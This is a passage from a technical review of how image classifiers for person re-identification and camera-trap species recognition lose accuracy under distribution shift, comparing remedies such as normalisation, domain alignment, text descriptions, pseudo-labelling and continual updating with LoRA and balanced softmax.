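Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They calculated each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy under a given condition beyond what its accuracy on the original images predicts. Across the models that had special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

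Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. But training on brightness changes or blur did not make models substantially more robust to those shifts.

Chen and colleagues tested 21 re-ID methods on corrupted versions of standard datasets. They applied one of 20 corruptions to each test image at one of five severities, both chosen at random. When both query and gallery images were corrupted, the mAP of Bag of Tricks on Market-1501 fell from 0.85 to 0.08, and that of TransReID fell from 0.89 to 0.27.

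Chen and colleagues tested models trained on Market-1501 on MSMT17. Across methods, mAP on MSMT17 correlated at 0.97 with mAP on corrupted Market-1501 images, but at only 0.22 with mAP on clean ones. They wrote that this "clearly refutes" the idea that robustness to synthetic corruption does not help with natural shifts.

| | Taori and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Object classification | Re-ID |
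| Models | 204 | 21 methods |
| Natural shift in the main correlation | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | Market-1501 to MSMT17 |
| Adjusted for accuracy on clean images? | Yes | No |
| Correlation with corruption robustness | 0.24 | 0.97 |

### Whether the two results conflict

Adjusting for accuracy cannot account for the difference, because clean accuracy hardly predicts accuracy on MSMT17 in the re-ID results. The partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of clean accuracy, would still be about 0.97 or higher, whatever the correlation between the clean and corrupted scores. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since even with only ten independent methods, a correlation of 0.97 would have a 95% interval of 0.87 to 0.99.

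The kind of shift probably matters more. MSMT17 has different cameras and much more varied light than Market-1501, and several of the corruptions change light, contrast and sharpness. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, so it should differ less from the original in these respects. There was also little robustness to predict on ImageNetV2. The largest gain that Taori and colleagues highlight there among the more accurate models is 2.1 percentage points, and measurement noise weakens any correlation when differences are that small. They reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts, so the small differences are only part of the explanation.

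Their study also found an exception on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where a model trained with two methods of altering images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Synthetic changes can therefore help with a natural shift, but the benefit depends on the shift.

A common cause, networks' dependence on stored statistics of their training images, may explain much of the correlation in re-ID. Chen and colleagues found that taking a network's features from before its last batch normalisation layer raised mAP on corrupted images from 0.15 to 0.18 but lowered mAP on clean images from 0.86 to 0.80. They suggest that the statistics stored in that layer do not suit corrupted images. The tests with per-camera normalisation showed that such statistics also reduce accuracy on new cameras. A network that depends less on them should do better on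 both corrupted images and new cameras, even if training on noisy images does not improve its accuracy in a new city.

Chen and colleagues went beyond comparing different methods by training one model repeatedly and varying how often the training erased random patches of the images. Accuracy on corrupted images and on MSMT17 again rose and fell together, so differences between network designs cannot be the only cause. However, this does not show that corruption robustness itself improved accuracy on MSMT17.

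The two studies are therefore compatible, and the claim of a refutation is too strong. Corruption tests seem able to rank how well re-ID models transfer between camera networks, at least from Market-1501 to MSMT17, but they do not provide a general measure of robustness to natural shift.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most favourable recent result comes from street scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examined models trained on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, to label every pixel as road, car, person or another class. It compared their scores under medium-severity synthetic corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in bad weather and at night. It found a very strong positive correlation, and a stronger one for the worst-case corruption. The paper concludes that researchers do not need to photograph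 such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same analysis within a larger benchmark, so it is not a separate confirmation.

The street-scene test should adjust for accuracy by reporting how much better the corrupted images predict ACDC scores than the clean images do. If some models are better at labelling streets in general, they will score higher on both the corrupted images and ACDC, and the correlation will be strong even if corruption robustness adds nothing to the prediction. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy alone predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The test also suits the method unusually well, because the corruption list includes imitations of snow, fog and changes in brightness.

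Other recent results are less favourable. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared vision transformers trained in three ways and found that they ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, the fine-tuned model scored 0.75, the model trained from scratch scored 0.72, and the three models that had learned from another network scored about 0.71. This is weak evidence because two of the three groups contain only one training run, but it agrees with the older ImageNet finding.

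In re-ID, the choice of corruption also affects how methods rank. *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) used Market-1501 images with five corruptions to compare methods that adapt a model while it is in use. Under blur and changes in brightness, the methods ranked much as they did in the paper's main tests. Under noise, several otherwise weaker methods became more competitive. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) treats synthetic corruptions and natural shifts as complementary and tests both, which is the safer practice.

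### How far simulation can go

The best argument for simulation is that it can be useful without looking real. It can produce rare combinations on demand, label them perfectly and change one condition at a time, which real recordings seldom allow. It also avoids filming people without their consent, as Chen and colleagues mention. Performance on corrupted images was a good predictor of how re-ID models ranked after one real change of dataset, and images of generated people were better training data than images of real people from another campus. A developer who can describe the conditions at a site may be able to choose a model and find its main weaknesses before installing any cameras.

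Testing models on artificially corrupted images can help an operator choose between them, but the operator also needs to know how accurate the chosen model will be. Suppose three models score 30%, 20% and 10% on corrupted images. They might score 75%, 70% and 65% at one site and 35%, 25% and 15% at another. The corruption test ranks them correctly for both sites, but only the first site might be worth equipping. To predict accuracy at a site, the simulation would need to include the conditions found there, in the same combinations and at the same frequencies.

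A simulation also needs checking against real images. The 2025 study could compare synthetic corruptions with real bad weather only because ACDC already contained photographs of it. For a new forest, or a city where people dress differently, someone still has to collect a sample of local images to find out whether the simulation left out something important.

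## Which remedies reduce the loss, and by how much?

Labelled images from the same region as the new site help most. Camera-trap classifiers trained with them have reached about 90% accuracy at new sites in Britain and Africa. In Britain, though, a European model with no local training did as well on the animal groups its labels covered. Training methods that use no images from the new site usually add a few percentage points over a plain baseline built on the same pretrained network. Unlabelled images from the site should help more than these methods but less than labelled images, though the large gains that one 2026 paper reports for them are hard to trust.

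### Normalising each image separately

Instance normalisation resembles the batch normalisation described earlier, but it takes the mean and spread from a single image. For feature c at position p in the image,

output_c(p) = γ_c · (x_c(p) − μ_c) / √(σ_c² + ε) + β_c

where μ_c and σ_c² are the feature's mean and variance over all positions in that image, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The network stores no averages from its old cameras, so none can become outdated.

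Suppose a feature has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 at four positions. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the outputs are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. A dimmer camera that halves every value gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the outputs stay the same.

The same step also removes useful information. For example, a person dressed all in pale grey and one all in dark grey differ mainly in overall brightness, which the normalisation removes. Designers therefore apply it in only some layers, or try to restore the removed information that helps identify people.

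SNR is a module that restores such information. *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (Li, Gong and Zhang, 2026) lists results for SNR added to GN, another normalisation method. The mAP of a model trained on DukeMTMC-reID and tested on Market-1501 rose from 0.343 to 0.369. When the datasets were swapped, it rose only from 0.340 to 0.347. GN already normalises features, so the gain over a plain network could be larger.

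A variant gives the normalised features the statistics of another domain:

f_new = σ_B · (f_A − μ_A) / σ_A + μ_B

The network can then train on a person from Beijing as if a camera in North Carolina had taken the picture, and the identity label stays correct. *AIDA-ReID* (May 2026) blends the statistics of several training datasets this way. Adding this blending to IDM++, an earlier method of the same kind, raised mAP by 1.2 to 2.9 points on three unseen datasets, or about 2 points on average. The paper reports an average gain of 6.0 points for its full system, but its results table lists the same scores for the full system as for IDM++ with this blending alone.

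### Aligning domains or weighting the worst one

Three older training objectives use the domain labels of the training images. CORAL computes a covariance matrix for each domain, which records how each pair of features varies together, and penalises differences between the matrices:

penalty = λ · ‖C_A − C_B‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. DANN trains a second network to predict an image's domain from the main network's features. It reverses the sign of the gradient passed from the second network back to the main network, so the main network learns features that make the domain harder to predict.

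GroupDRO leaves the features alone and minimises the loss of the worst domain:

min over w of [ max over d of loss_d(w) ]

where w stands for the network's weights and d for a training domain. In practice, it multiplies each domain's importance by exp(η · loss_d) after each batch, where η is a small constant, and rescales the results to add up to one.

CORAL, DANN and GroupDRO have not helped much with camera traps in tests on WILDS and SatoyamaCT. For CORAL and DANN, a likely reason is that the mix of species differs between cameras. If 80% of one camera's images show deer and 80% of another's show boar, features that separate deer from boar must have different distributions at the two cameras. Both methods penalise that difference, so they push the network to confuse the species. With GroupDRO, the worst training domain may be the one with the blurriest pictures, in which case giving those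 pictures more weight teaches the network little about a new camera.

### Descriptions of people

CLIP learned from captioned images to give an image and its description similar embeddings. Li and colleagues reason that a description of a person leaves out the camera and the lighting, so matching images to text should make a re-ID model less dependent on them.

The method, MUVA, trains in two stages. It uses four sentence templates, for the whole person, the head, the upper body and the legs. Training fills the blanks in each template with artificial words, which are lists of numbers that work like words inside CLIP. In the first stage, CLIP stays fixed while training adjusts each person's artificial words until the text matches that person's images. In the second stage, the words stay fixed while the image encoder learns to place each image near the right person's text. An extra module finds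 the body parts in each crop, which should handle irregular crops better than cutting every image into equal strips.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately, which shows how much of the result comes from each. The table gives mAP:

| Version | Market-1501 to MSMT17 | MSMT17 to Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP image encoder, whole person, no text | 0.252 | 0.526 |
| Whole person, with text | 0.260 | 0.519 |
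| Body parts, no text | 0.267 | 0.568 |
| Body parts, with text (full MUVA) | 0.276 | 0.595 |
| Full MUVA, trained on the test dataset's own training images | 0.722 | 0.882 |

The full method gains 0.024 over the simplest version on MSMT17, about a twentieth of the lost accuracy, and 0.069 on Market-1501, about a fifth. Text contributes at most 0.027 of these gains, and it did not help consistently without the body parts. The artificial words are fitted to the training images, so they may also encode something about the cameras.

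The pretrained network probably matters more than either addition. Even the simplest version scored an mAP of 0.252 on MSMT17, compared with 0.095 for the camera-based normalisation of Zhuang and colleagues, which used an older network. Pretraining can't explain the whole gap, though, because another CLIP-based method in the same comparison scored only 0.202.

### Descriptions of species

The system in *WildIng* (January 2026) uses ordinary words. ChatGPT writes several descriptions of each species. For each camera-trap crop, LLaVA, a multimodal model that can answer questions about pictures, describes the animal. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, converts the crop and all the descriptions into embeddings. The score for each species is

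S = α · sim(crop, species text) + (1 − α) · sim(description of crop, species text)

where sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and α is 0.5. During training on African images, only a small network that adjusts LLaVA's descriptions changes.

The paper trained several models on 230,971 crops from Snapshot Serengeti and tested them on the Terra Incognita images from the United States. In the table below, an adapter is a small trainable layer added to a fixed model. The last row shows how the same kind of adapter performs when trained on American images.

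| Model | Camera-trap training images | Accuracy at cameras in the US training set | Accuracy at other US cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| Long-CLIP | None | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Long-CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| CLIP with adapter | US | 79.5% | 69.1% |

Ordinary training on African images lowered accuracy at American cameras. The CLIP adapter reached 84.8% on new Serengeti images, but at American cameras it was less accurate than CLIP with no camera-trap training. WildIng avoids this drop, so it beats the Long-CLIP adapter by about 20 points. Its advantage over Long-CLIP with no camera-trap training is smaller, at 8 points on one test set and 2 on the other. The 2-point gain is about the size of the standard deviation between training runs.

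The descriptions account for only part of that advantage. Long-CLIP scored 46.7% and 37.2%, about 3 points below WildIng, using fixed phrases about camera traps instead of descriptions and no further training. WildIng's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model writes the species descriptions. It fell to at most 30% on the first test set and 23% on the second when LLaMA, Qwen or Phi wrote them instead of ChatGPT.

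These results also help interpret the 2018 study by Beery and colleagues, which introduced the American images. Long-CLIP had no camera-trap training on either the familiar or the new cameras in that dataset, yet it scored 5 points lower on the new ones. Some of the gap between the two groups is therefore probably due to harder images from the new cameras.

### General multimodal models

WildIng provides a limited test of a general multimodal model on camera-trap images. Accuracy was 33.6% and 26.7% when the system used only LLaVA's descriptions of the crops, and 40.3% and 39.1% when it used only Long-CLIP embeddings of the crops, with the same species texts. Converting a picture into a short description loses details that distinguish similar species.

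In re-ID, Li and colleagues used CogVLM, another multimodal model, to mark body parts in the training images. CogVLM sometimes drew a box around the whole person when prompted for the legs, and correcting such boxes raised MUVA's mAP on Market-1501 from 0.577 to 0.595. CogVLM would be too slow for a live search because it took about 7 seconds per image, whereas MUVA processes 64 images in 0.07 seconds.

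Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. A useful new test would compare a current model with a fine-tuned classifier on crops from unseen cameras, measuring accuracy, cost and speed.

### Unlabelled images from the new site

An operator can collect unlabelled images as soon as the cameras are running. The simplest way to use them is to calculate each camera's statistics, which raised rank-1 accuracy by 16 points in the Duke-to-Market test described earlier. Pseudo-labelling goes further by training the model on labels it has predicted for them.

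For re-ID, the model computes embeddings of the new images, and a clustering program groups those that lie close together. Training then treats each group as one person. After each round of training, the model recomputes the embeddings and the program groups them again. If most of the first groups are correct, the model learns what the same person looks like on different local cameras.

If the first groups are wrong, training can reinforce the errors. Suppose the program joins images whose embeddings are less than 1.0 apart:

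| Pair of images | Distance before training | Distance after a round |
|---|---|---|
| Same person on two cameras | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Two strangers on one camera | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When clustering groups different people together and splits one person's images between two groups, training pulls the different people's images closer together and pushes the one person's images apart. The next round of clustering then repeats the error with higher confidence. The training loss still falls, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Removing each camera's offset before clustering should reduce this particular error.

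Species classifiers carry the same risk. A common safeguard is to keep only confident predictions, but in Wakayama one model labelled boar as deer with 97% confidence or more. Such images would pass almost any confidence threshold, and training on them would reinforce the error.

*AIDA-ReID* reports very high scores for adaptation with unlabelled images. With labelled images from Market-1501 and unlabelled images from MSMT17, its mAP on MSMT17 was 0.589, about twice what MUVA achieved without any MSMT17 images. With the datasets swapped, its mAP on Market-1501 was 0.896, slightly higher than the best of the four methods that Huaman and colleagues tested with labelled Market-1501 images on the same type of network. The paper gives no baseline with ordinary training for these runs.

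*AIDA-ReID*'s test of source-free adaptation is harder to accept. In this setting, the operator receives a trained model but not the original training images, which may be private. The paper reports an mAP of 0.864 on Market-1501, 0.848 on DukeMTMC-reID and 0.595 on MSMT17, but it lists the same three datasets as the labelled sources for pretraining. It doesn't state whether pretraining excluded each target dataset in turn. If it didn't, the model had already trained on labelled images from the supposedly new place.

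The paper's comparison table also swaps the MSMT17 and CUHK03 results for at least two earlier methods, as the table by Li and colleagues shows. The paper attributes the refinement to pseudo-labels, but its algorithm has no step that assigns them, and the paper does not test what happens when the initial pseudo-labels are wrong. These figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

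### Labelled images from the region

In the WildIng experiments, the CLIP adapter scored 69.1% at new American cameras after training on 12,313 labeled American images, and 16.2% after training on nearly 19 times as many African ones. Part of the gain from local labels comes from learning the American species, which few of the African images show.

For his British system, Fergus started with DeepFaune's classifier, which already recognised European animals. He replaced its last layer with one for 28 British classes and trained only that layer for five passes through the data. He then also trained the last 4 of the network's 24 main blocks, at a learning rate a hundred times lower, so that the network would adapt without losing what it had already learned.

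The training set had 42,719 cropped images from an archive that took a decade to build. A full training run took about 44 minutes on one graphics processor and used 3.8 GB of its memory and 0.19 kWh of electricity. For a small team, most of the work is therefore collecting and labelling the images.

The table shows accuracy on the images from MammalWeb, the citizen-science archive. Version 1.2 starts from an older DeepFaune model, and version 1.3 from DeepFaune v1.5.0. SpeciesNet is Google's global classifier. The "broad groups" columns accept labels such as "squirrel" for a grey squirrel. The last column covers the 26 contributors with no known overlap with the training archive, so it is the best test of unseen sites.

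| Model | Exact species, all images | Broad groups, all images | Broad groups, 26 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| British model, version 1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| British model, version 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

Fine-tuning raised exact-species accuracy by more than 30 percentage points over DeepFaune v1.5.0, mostly because DeepFaune has no separate labels for several British species. The British models and DeepFaune were about equally accurate at classifying animals into broad groups at unseen sites. Local training gave the model more useful labels but did not make it clearly better at recognising animals in new places.

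The extra labels matter to conservationists because British law protects red squirrels and treats grey ones as an invasive species. But both British models labelled all three red squirrel images as grey, so the test provides no evidence that they can tell the two apart at new sites. Extra labels also make new errors possible. Version 1.2 labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species absent from the test set. Version 1.3 reduced this to 126.

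Fergus also trained on random subsets of the crops. Accuracy on broad groups was 88.7% with 10% of the crops, about 150 per class on average, and 87.9% with all of them under the same procedure. He cites an older study by Schneider and colleagues in which classes with fewer than 500 training images had an average recall of 0.75, so modern pretraining may have reduced the number of labels needed. But a random tenth of the crops probably still includes most of the cameras, so the result suggests that more pictures from the same places add little. It doesn't show that 4,270 crops from a single wood would be enough.

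### Detecting first and naming second

A separate detector, as in Fergus's British system, helps because one detector can learn from millions of images worldwide how to find animals. The regional classifier then needs to learn only the local species.

Cropping also makes the animal larger in the classifier's input. Suppose an animal is 100 pixels wide in a picture 2,048 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole picture to 224 pixels leaves the animal 11 pixels wide. If the system instead crops the animal with a margin of 20 pixels on each side and enlarges the crop to 224 pixels, the animal is 160 pixels wide. Enlarging the crop adds no detail, but it preserves recorded detail that shrinking the whole picture would lose.

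Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, compared this approach with single-stage models, which find and name animals in one step. All the regional models trained on the same collection of images from sub-Saharan Africa. The two-stage model's classifier trained on 52,292 of these images, covering 33 kinds of animal. The test images came from sites in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that had no images in the regional training set.

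| Model | Animal found | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MegaDetector and regional classifier | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| YOLOv10x, single-stage | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x, single-stage | 75.5% | 54.7% |
| SpeciesNet, two-stage, global | 97.7% | 53.0% |

YOLOv10x correctly classified 72% of the animals it detected. If it had detected 98.4% of the animals and classified them correctly at the same rate, its accuracy would have been about 71%. Missed animals therefore account for somewhat less than half of its 34.5-point deficit, and less accurate classification accounts for the rest.

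The experiment shows that the two-stage design works well in combination with additional training, but it can't separate their effects. Fergus attributes the gap to the design because the regional training data were the same, but MegaDetector had also trained on millions of other images, and the classifier started from the pretrained DINOv3. Fergus could isolate the effect of the design by training a separate detector and classifier on the regional images alone.

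SpeciesNet scored low mostly because it is cautious about naming a species. It named one in only 57% of images but was right in 93.6% of those. In another 31.7% of images, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. It was right at some level in about 85% of images, which may be enough for sorting a survey but not for an alert about a particular species.

The test excludes empty frames, so it does not measure how often a detector mistakes patches of grass for animals, a frequent error of the British system's detector. The 90.1% is best read as accuracy on pictures that contain an animal.

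The African model runs in Trap Tracker RT, software that lets a reserve process images on its own computer and send alerts. In laboratory tests, it sent an alert about 6 seconds after an upload finished. On eight processor threads without a graphics processor, it handled 19 images a minute, about a quarter of the speed of YOLOv10x, but Fergus considers this enough for a typical camera network.

Five organisations use the software, and most of their projects still run single-stage models. At one Kenyan site, an elephant alert from YOLO26x opens a valve on the water supply to a well. Fergus reports no accuracy measurements from these deployments, so it is still unknown whether the two-stage model's advantage holds in daily use.

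### Gains from data and gains from method

MUVA's results allow a direct comparison between adding training datasets and improving the method. The table gives mAP, with the best single training dataset in the first column of results:

| Tested on | Best single dataset | Three other datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 0.595 | 0.667 | 0.072 |
| MSMT17 | 0.276 | 0.345 | 0.069 |
| CUHK03 | 0.402 | 0.486 | 0.084 |

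On MSMT17, the extra datasets added 0.069, almost three times the 0.024 from MUVA's own innovations. On Market-1501, the two gains were about equal. The mixtures also contain more images, but the size-limited test by Huaman and colleagues suggests that variety accounts for much of the benefit.

Some apparent gains from a method also come from other people's pretraining data. In Fergus's British experiments, switching from a DINOv2-based starting model to a DINOv3-based one raised average accuracy on broad groups from 87.9% to 90.3%, with the same local images and training procedure. But among the 26 contributors without known overlap, accuracy was 90.3% with the older model and 90.4% with the newer one. The newer model's benefit at new sites is therefore uncertain.

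### Test images in the training data

The training data of large pretrained models may include the test images, which would make a new site look easier than it is. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so outsiders can't rule out that they include pictures from Market-1501 or Terra Incognita. This overlap would probably inflate scores less than training on the same images with their labels, since a web caption would rarely identify which pictures show the same person.

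For the African test, Fergus found no exact copies of test images in the regional training set. A search for similar pictures produced 7,042 candidates, but none was a copy. This check did not cover SpeciesNet's 65 million training images, but any overlap there would have helped SpeciesNet, which still had the lowest accuracy. MegaDetector's training images come from many projects and could include some from the test cameras. If they do, MegaDetector might miss more animals at a reserve with entirely new cameras than the 1.6% it missed in this test.

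## Does a deployed model stay accurate, and can its operator tell?

A camera trap classifier's accuracy can vary from month to month at the same site as leaves fall, snow covers the ground, and species come and go. Updating the model with local images helps at many sites, but careless updating can make the model much worse than not updating it at all. Neither the model's confidence nor its agreement with other models is a reliable sign that accuracy has dropped. An operator can get a usable estimate of accuracy by labelling a few hundred randomly chosen images.

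### One site over time

Most of the tests described so far moved a model to a new place. Jeon, Tian and colleagues instead followed 546 camera traps over time in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (March 2026). Their benchmark, StreamTrap, draws on 17 public datasets and includes only cameras with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months.

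Each camera's images were divided into 30-day intervals, and any interval with fewer than 200 images was merged into a neighbouring one. A model can train on labelled images from every interval so far and is tested on images from the next, much as an ecologist might label the spring's pictures and then want to classify the summer's. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each species. It is then averaged over intervals.

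The starting model was BioCLIP 2, a newer version of the species model that did poorly in Wakayama. Used zero-shot, it converts each species' common name into an embedding and gives an image the name with the closest embedding. Its balanced accuracy averaged 84.3% across all cameras, versus 72.3% for CLIP. But its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and fell between 50% and 80% at 162, so the average is a poor estimate of its accuracy at any one camera.

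Jeon and colleagues then compared ways of updating the model at 20 cameras, which they chose to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracy:

| Model | Labelled images from the site | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot BioCLIP 2 | None | 75.8% |
| Naive updating | All past intervals | 53.2% |
| Updating with the paper's recipe | All past intervals | 82.2% |
| The same recipe, trained on the whole period | All intervals, including later ones | 90.4% |

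Naive updating trains all the network's weights on all the past images with the usual loss. It did worse than the zero-shot model at all 20 cameras, and at one camera accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The last row is an upper bound because it relies on training with future images, which an operator would not have.

The recipe helped mainly where the zero-shot model was weak. At the seven cameras where zero-shot accuracy was below 70%, it raised average accuracy from 63% to 80%. At the other 13, the average rose only from 82.9% to 83.5%, and accuracy fell by 1 to 7 points at five of them. The paper describes the recipe as consistently better than zero-shot, but its results show this only on average.

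### Why naive updating hurts

A camera trap photographs only the animals that pass it, so its labelled images are very unevenly distributed across species. In StreamTrap, the two most common species account for about 71% of a camera's images on average. A species may also be absent for months. If no boar pass the camera all winter, every training image from that period pushes the network's score for boar down. The updated model then misclassifies the boar that return in spring, even though the original model recognised boar well.

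The uneven mix does harm even without any change over time. When Jeon and colleagues trained a model naively on images from the whole period, it did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the 546 cameras.

Balanced accuracy also makes naive updating look worse than it would to some users because, like macro-F1, it counts a rare species as much as a common one. Someone who only needs to count a common species, such as deer, would see a smaller drop in accuracy.

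### How the recipe works

The recipe has two parts. One is a loss called balanced softmax, which takes the number of training images per species into account:

loss = −ln( n_y · exp(z_y) / Σ_c n_c · exp(z_c) )

Here z_c is the network's score for species c, n_c is the number of training images of that species, and y is the correct species. Suppose there are 900 images of deer and 100 of boar, and one image is too blurred to tell which it shows. With the usual loss, the network does best by giving deer a probability of 90%. With balanced softmax, the counts already supply the 9 to 1 ratio, so the network does best by giving both species the same score. The deployed system leaves out the counts and gives each species 50% for the blurred image. Training thus includes the correction for changed species frequencies, with an equal mix of species as the target.

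The other part is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how far training can move the network from its starting point. Training leaves a weight matrix W as it was and learns a small addition to it:

W_new = W + B · A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it has about a million weights. With the paper's width of 8, B and A together have only 16,384. So few weights cannot easily overwrite everything BioCLIP 2 learned from its original images.

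Balanced softmax and LoRA raised the score substantially only when used together. In a test with training images from the whole period at 20 cameras, the usual method scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%. Jeon and colleagues call them complementary, though the scores do not show why each needs the other.

With training images from the whole period, the recipe beat the zero-shot model at 474 of the 546 cameras. At most of the others, it trailed by 5 points or less. It trailed by more than 10 points at six cameras, where the training and test images differed sharply, for example with mostly daytime images in one set and mostly night images in the other.

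### How much the mix of species changes

Jeon and colleagues measure the change between two intervals by adding up the changes in each species' share of the images:

shift = Σ_c |p_c(next) − p_c(now)|

If a camera records 80% deer and 20% boar in one interval and 50% of each in the next, the shift is |0.5 − 0.8| + |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.6. The shift can range from 0 to 2, and it reaches 2 when the two intervals have no species in common. A camera's score is its average shift between consecutive intervals, so if the mix stayed at 50/50 for a third interval, this camera would score 0.3. The paper's two example cameras scored 0.12 and 0.77.

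The measure covers only the species mix, not the snow or the leaves. It also includes some chance variation. If the true mix stayed at 80/20 but each interval had only 20 separate animal visits, the measured shift between two intervals would still average about 0.2.

A model trained only on past images scored 8 points lower than one trained with the same recipe on images from the whole period. The paper attributes this gap mainly to changes between intervals. These changes probably explain part of it, but the second model also had more training images. Training the second model on a random sample of its images, no larger than the past-only set, would separate the two effects.

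### Whether updating can stop

An operator would like to update the model a few times and then leave it alone. To test this, Jeon and colleagues took eight cameras with more than a year of images, stopped updating at different points and tested each frozen model on the intervals that remained:

| Share of intervals used before freezing | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 76.2% | 73.1% | 77.8% | 82.7% | 84.9% |

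After a quarter of the intervals, the updated model was slightly worse than the original, so brief local training is not necessarily better than none. Accuracy was higher when updating continued for longer, but the models that trained longer were tested on later months, which may have been easier. Testing all the frozen models on the same final months would settle this. Eight cameras are also too few to say how long updating should continue at a typical site.

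The results do suggest that an operator should keep the original model and compare it with each update, because newer is not always better.

### What the benchmark assumes

The main tests assume that the operator knows which species occur at each camera, and they leave out any species with fewer than ten images in an interval. Jeon and colleagues relaxed each assumption at ten randomly chosen cameras:

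| Model | Local species list | All 1,096 classes in StreamTrap | Local list, rare species included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Updated with the recipe | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Recipe, trained on the whole period | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

Without a local species list, the zero-shot model lost 45 points, while the updated model lost 7 because it had learned which species to expect from its training images. Most ecologists have a regional list, which is longer than a single camera's list but much shorter than the full 1,096 classes. A zero-shot model's accuracy at a new site probably lies between its accuracy with a single camera's list and its accuracy with no list.

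All three scores were lower on rare species. The model trained on the whole period dropped the most and scored below the zero-shot model, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the common animals. Average accuracy on common species is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to monitor a threatened one.

The paper also reports three ways to improve an updated model afterwards. At 50 cameras, raising the scores of species with few or no recent training images increased balanced accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%, averaging the updated weights with the original ones increased it to 83.2%, and going back to a model from an earlier interval increased it to 86.1%. But the researchers used the future images' labels to choose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on them. For the third method, they picked whichever earlier model scored best on the next interval's test images. The highest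 of a dozen scores is partly due to chance, so some of that gain would disappear even if the operator could predict which earlier month the next one would resemble. Jeon and colleagues say that these results are upper bounds.

### Deciding when to update

Labelling images from every interval takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which updates are worthwhile. Jeon and colleagues collected cases from 80 cameras, half in which updating the model raised accuracy on the next interval and half in which it lowered it. They tried two rules that don't need labels for the new images. One updates the model when its confidence on them is low, and the other when their embeddings are far from those of the labelled images.

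The rules chose correctly between updating the model and skipping the update in 47% to 48% of cases, no better than chance. Following them gave a balanced accuracy of about 76%, compared with 77.4% for random choices and 87.8% for always choosing correctly. Skipping an update when updating was right lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 64.6%, and updating when skipping was right lowered it from 86.2% to 65.3%.

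These were simple rules, and better ones may exist. The even split between the two kinds of case was also artificial, so the experiment does not show whether always updating is a good policy in the field. An operator who has already labelled the new images doesn't need such a rule. They can hold some back and compare the old and new models on them, although the next month's images may still differ from the labelled ones.

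### Confidence as a warning

The confidence rule uses maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives to its top class. With scores of 4 for deer, 2 for boar and 1 for hare, and no temperature scaling, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the MSP is 0.84. A system can send an image to a person when its MSP is low, or average the MSP over all images from a site.

Jeon and colleagues compared each camera's average confidence, measured by maximum softmax probability (MSP), with the zero-shot model's accuracy there. The two were moderately correlated, but many cameras did not fit the pattern. Average confidence could therefore help an operator decide which sites to check first, but a site with high confidence may still need checking.

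One reason is that a classifier has to label an animal that isn't on its list as one that is, sometimes with a high probability. Shortcuts cause the same problem, as in the badger example, where the classifier was most confident when the background and the shape agreed. Calibrating the confidence beforehand doesn't solve this. In the test by Inoshita and colleagues, calibration made the confidence less accurate in Wakayama.

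### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify images that are unlike the training images. MSP is its simplest method. Another, the energy score, uses the overall level of the scores as well as the differences between them:

energy-based score = ln Σ_c exp(z_c)

An image with class scores of 10 and 8 has the same MSP, 0.88, as an image with scores of 2 and 0. But the energy-based score is 10.1 for the first image and 2.1 for the second, and the lower score may mean that the second image resembles neither class. A third method measures how far an image's features lie from those of each training class, relative to that class's normal spread.

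Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar images is the wrong goal for a safety monitor. An operator wants to catch wrong answers, and unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images can discard correct answers and miss errors on familiar images.

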